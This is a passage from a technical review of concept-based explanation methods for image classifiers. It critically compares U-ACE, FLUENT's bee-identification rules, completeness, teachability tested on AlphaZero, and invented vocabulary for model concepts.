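Piratla and colleagues first tested U-ACE on networks for which they knew what the model should use. They pasted a U or a Z into the corner of photographs of cars and planes, then trained three networks on images in which the U appeared with cars always, half the time or never. The importance U-ACE gave "U" for cars correctly fell from positive to negative across the three, but the competing methods also passed this test. They then added animal names, which are irrelevant to cars and planes, to the concept vocabulary. With 50 animal names added, U-ACE still ranked the relevant concepts high, while two other CLIP-based methods got worse as names were added.

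For a more realistic test, they used 730 concepts to explain 50 scenes of a Places365 classifier. They ranked the concepts by importance, scaled the ranks from 0 to 1, and compared each method with a regression on human concept labels. They also measured how much the ranks changed between ADE20k and Pascal, the two probe datasets that gave such different explanations in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

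| Method | Difference from human-label explanation, ADE20k | Difference from human-label explanation, Pascal | Change between datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 0.41 |
| TCAV | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Method based on LF-CBM | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Regression on CLIP scores | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| U-ACE | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

U-ACE comes closest to the human-label explanation and changes least. But that explanation is a poor standard, because it changed by 0.41 for the same classifier when the photographs changed. It also shows which objects are associated with a prediction, not which ones the network uses.

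The most useful result comes from ImageNet, where annotators had identified features that classifiers rely on by accident, such as a door in pictures of doormats. Piratla and colleagues tested 40 classes that each had a known feature of this kind, using a vocabulary of 2,020 words. U-ACE ranked the feature among its top ten concepts for 25 classes, compared with 22 and 14 for the two other CLIP-based methods, and among its top 50 for 36 classes. Piratla and colleagues did not count how many of the other top concepts were wrong.

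None of these tests includes a concept that the model relies on but the analyst can barely detect, which is where shrinkage does the most harm. U-ACE estimates each concept's importance and a margin of error, but Piratla and colleagues rank the concepts by the ratio of the two. From that ratio alone, a reader can't tell an unimportant concept from a badly measured one. A better report would give both numbers separately.

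### Combining fallible detectors with the predicted class

Mirhaji and colleagues handle detection errors differently in their method, FLUENT. It keeps all of the expert's concepts and uses the known error rates of the detectors to work out which expert rule the bee most probably satisfies. It also counts the predicted class as evidence. The score of a rule r is

P(predicted class | class of r) × Σ Π P(detector output for concept i | cᵢ) P(cᵢ)

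The product runs over the concepts that the rule mentions, and the sum runs over every combination of true values cᵢ that satisfies the rule. FLUENT divides each rule's score by the total for all rules to get its confidence, then selects the rule with the highest confidence. It then marks a patch of the photograph for each concept that should be present. For concepts that should be absent, it shows a similar photograph of a bee that has them.

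#### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally common classes of bees and one concept, fuzziness. Bees of class 1 are fuzzy and bees of class 2 are not. The fuzz detector has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.3. The classifier is right 95% of the time for each class. For one photograph, the detector outputs "fuzzy" and the classifier predicts class 2.

| Rule | Classifier | Detector | Prior | Score | Confidence |
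|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy (class 1) | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0150 | 10% |
| Not fuzzy (class 2) | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1425 | 90% |

FLUENT selects "not fuzzy" with 90% confidence, although the only component trained to detect fuzz, used alone, would give a 67% probability that the bee is fuzzy. The classifier outweighs this detector because its prediction favours class 2 by 19 to 1, while the detector favours class 1 by only 2 to 1.

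This is a correct inference about the bee. If the classifier is nearly always right and bees of class 2 are never fuzzy, a prediction of class 2 is excellent evidence that this bee is not fuzzy. A person who trusted an entomologist's identification would likewise discount a blurry glimpse of fuzz.

The explanation "class 2, because it is not fuzzy" is circular as an account of the classification, since the only support for "not fuzzy" is the prediction of class 2. If the classifier had predicted class 1 for the same photograph, with the same detector output, the selected rule would have been "fuzzy", with 97% confidence. The explanation follows the label, so it would look equally convincing whether the label was right or wrong. A detector could overrule this classifier only if its true positive rate were more than 19 times its false positive rate, for example 96% against 5%.

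Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule "is not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process". FLUENT translates the prediction into an expert's terms, which can help someone learn to identify bees. But users may still mistake the rule for the classifier's reason, since it appears next to the prediction.

#### Results on bees

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT on 600 field photographs, 200 from each group. The table gives results for five of the 12 networks, with accuracies in per cent.

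| Network | Predicted class | Concepts (mean) | Selected rule | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.7 | 96.4 | 85.8 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 0.77 |
| SigLIP 2 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 58.5 | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, without supervised fine-tuning | 63.3 | 68.3 | 43.8 | 0.63 |

For all 12 networks, the selected rule was right less often than the predicted class, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2-L, FLUENT selected the rule of a different group for 83 photographs, and the counts imply that the classifier labeled all of them correctly. The user would therefore see a correct label next to a rule for another group. Mean confidence did not indicate the problem, since it was higher for this network than for any other.

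Good concept detection did not guarantee good rules either. ResNet-50 had much weaker detectors than ConvNeXt V2-L but selected the right rule slightly more often. Mirhaji and colleagues point out that they measured concept accuracy on curated examples, while bees in the field may be partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle.

How FLUENT combines evidence may add to the errors. It treats the concepts as independent, with prior probabilities of about two thirds for a fuzzy body and one third for each of the others. Before any evidence from a photograph, these assumptions give the bumble bee rule 64% of the total weight, the hairy leg rule 32% and the sweat bee rule 4%, although the groups are equally common. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring can favour shorter rules, and the sweat bee rule is twice as long as the others.

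#### Why the bee test cannot detect circularity

The main weakness is in the labels, because nobody checked which concepts were visible in each photograph. Every sweat bee is labelled as carrying pollen, just as every photograph of a bird species had the same attributes after the vote within species. Each group also has only one rule, so selecting the right rule is the same as selecting the right group. A program that ignored the concepts and printed the rule of the predicted class would give completely circular explanations, yet it would have scored 99.7% with ConvNeXt V2-L, compared with FLUENT's 85.8%, and would have beaten FLUENT with every other network too.

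Even the figures for the predicted class may be too high. All 600 test photographs were among those used to estimate the classifier's error rates, and 447 appear to come from the same observation of a bee as a training photograph.

A sweat bee without pollen satisfies none of the three rules, but FLUENT always selects one. If it selects the rule for the right group, users see an explanation that includes pollen the bee doesn't have. The explanation also marks a patch for the pollen, because covering one patch always lowers the detector's score more than covering any other.

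A second test on synthetic images is more informative because each class has two rules. The predicted class contributes equally to both, so the choice between them depends only on the concept detectors. The images contain abstract patterns with invented names, and each of the six rules mentions eight of them. Without supervised fine-tuning, ConvNeXt V2-L predicted the class correctly for 94.7% of images, but its concept detectors were only 56.9% accurate. FLUENT selected the right rule for 54.0% of images, little better than the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two rules of the right class. With fine-tuning, concept accuracy was 93.3% and rule accuracy 93.7%. The concepts could also correct the classifier's errors. One ResNet-50 classifier was right for only 39.0% of images, but the selected rule belonged to the right class for 85.3%.

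The bee test could use the same design. An expert could write separate rules for sweat bees with and without pollen, and someone could record what is visible in each photograph. FLUENT could then score well only if its detectors responded to pollen.

### Criteria that do not start from detection accuracy

Cut-offs, shrinkage and FLUENT all start with a concept a person has named and measure how well a detector finds it. Other criteria are based on what a concept contributes to a model or a learner.

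#### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, judge a whole set of concepts by whether it retains the information that the model needs. They compute the concept scores from a layer's activations, train a small network to turn the scores back into activations, and let the rest of the original model make its prediction from these. Completeness is

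η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores, A_model is the accuracy of the original model, and A_guess is that of random guessing. If a classifier of the three bee groups is 95% accurate and the concept scores support 80%, completeness is (0.80 − 0.33)/(0.95 − 0.33), or about 0.76.

Completeness measures a set of concepts as a whole. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of its inputs are 1, where each input is a fair coin toss. Someone who knows all but one of the inputs can only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last input raises it to 1. If we chose concepts by how well each one predicts the output on its own, we would reject all of these inputs.

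Completeness is a good test for missing concepts, but a poor test of whether the model uses the concepts in the set. Fuzz and leg hair together determine a bee's group, since only sweat bees lack both. Accurate scores for those two concepts would therefore be complete. An analyst who stopped there would leave out the green head, even if the network recognised sweat bees almost entirely by it. Three copies of the class scores, renamed as concepts, would also be complete.

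Kumar and Ahuja's experiment showed that the small network can also compensate for meaningless concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) adds that training this network can take a long time. Yeh and colleagues themselves note that a set of concepts can be highly complete yet make no sense to people, and suggest that the model may then rely on concepts that are hard to explain.

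#### Teachability

A concept without a human name has no human labels, so no one can measure the accuracy of its detector. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) proposes another test for such concepts and applies it to the chess program AlphaZero. A concept, defined as a unit of knowledge, passes if it can be taught to another player and helps that player solve new problems.

To find candidates, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a direction in its activations along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, and preferred directions with few non-zero components. They then tested each candidate in three steps:

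1. They found a student that did not know the concept. This was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept.
2. They trained the student to imitate the final version's moves on some of these positions.
3. They tested whether it chose the same moves as the final version on the remaining positions.

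As a control, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less on the concept's positions. Fifty rounds of training on a small set of the concept's own positions achieved what would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. The selection removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers then filtered the rest for novelty, keeping concepts that AlphaZero learned late and that were absent from top-level human games, and turned them into puzzles for grandmasters.

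The test on new positions matters because each direction is derived from AlphaZero's choices, so it is bound to agree with them on the positions used to find it. Success on new positions shows that the examples have something useful in common, but not what it is. If someone selected photographs with a "dense leg hair" detector that actually responded to the whole bee, a student could learn from them to recognise hairy leg bees without using the legs. Teachability is therefore better evidence that a direction contains knowledge than that its name is right.

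#### New words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that the problem starts with the names for concepts, because people and machines divide the world differently and an existing word may not match anything in the model. They propose inventing words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. These words should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

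In the bee example, a network might respond to a metallic sheen on any curved surface, which overlaps with "green head and thorax" but is not the same. A detector for the expert's phrase would then perform poorly, and an accuracy cut-off would exclude it, even though the network's own concept was consistent. A new word would let an analyst describe that concept without treating it as the same as the expert's.

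The evidence so far is about using new words to control models. Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. Length and variety are already familiar ideas, so these experiments do not show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a machine. The AlphaZero study comes closer to showing this. A new word can also hide a circular explanation, because a reader may not notice when it is only another name for "bumble bee".

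Another option is to keep the familiar words but test their scores. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) alters regions of retinal images and checks whether the concept scores respond consistently and in the right places.

### Comparing the rules

A detector that copies the class can satisfy every rule in the table, so none of them replaces a test within a single class.

| Rule | Admits | Excludes or reduces | Fails to catch |
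|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy cut-off | Concepts detected with at least 70% accuracy | Poorly detected concepts, even if the model relies on them | Detectors that respond to the class or its usual surroundings |
| Label-free filters | Short, distinct phrases that CLIP finds in the images and the network's features can reproduce | Class names, duplicates and concepts that CLIP detects poorly | Copies of the class under a different name |
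| More learnable than the class | Concepts that are easier to detect than the class | Weak concepts that jointly determine the prediction | Easy but irrelevant concepts |
| U-ACE | All concepts, with weights that depend on noise | Noisy concepts, even if the model uses nothing else | Copies of the class, which have little noise |
| FLUENT | Every concept in the expert's rules | Anything outside those rules | Concepts inferred from the predicted class |
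| Completeness | Sets of concepts that preserve the model's accuracy | Sets that lack necessary information | Meaningless or copied concepts that preserve accuracy |
| Teachability | Directions whose examples help a student with new cases | Concepts that the student already knows or cannot learn | Wrong names for useful directions |
| New words | Model concepts that have no human name | Existing words that fit the model badly | New names for the class itself |
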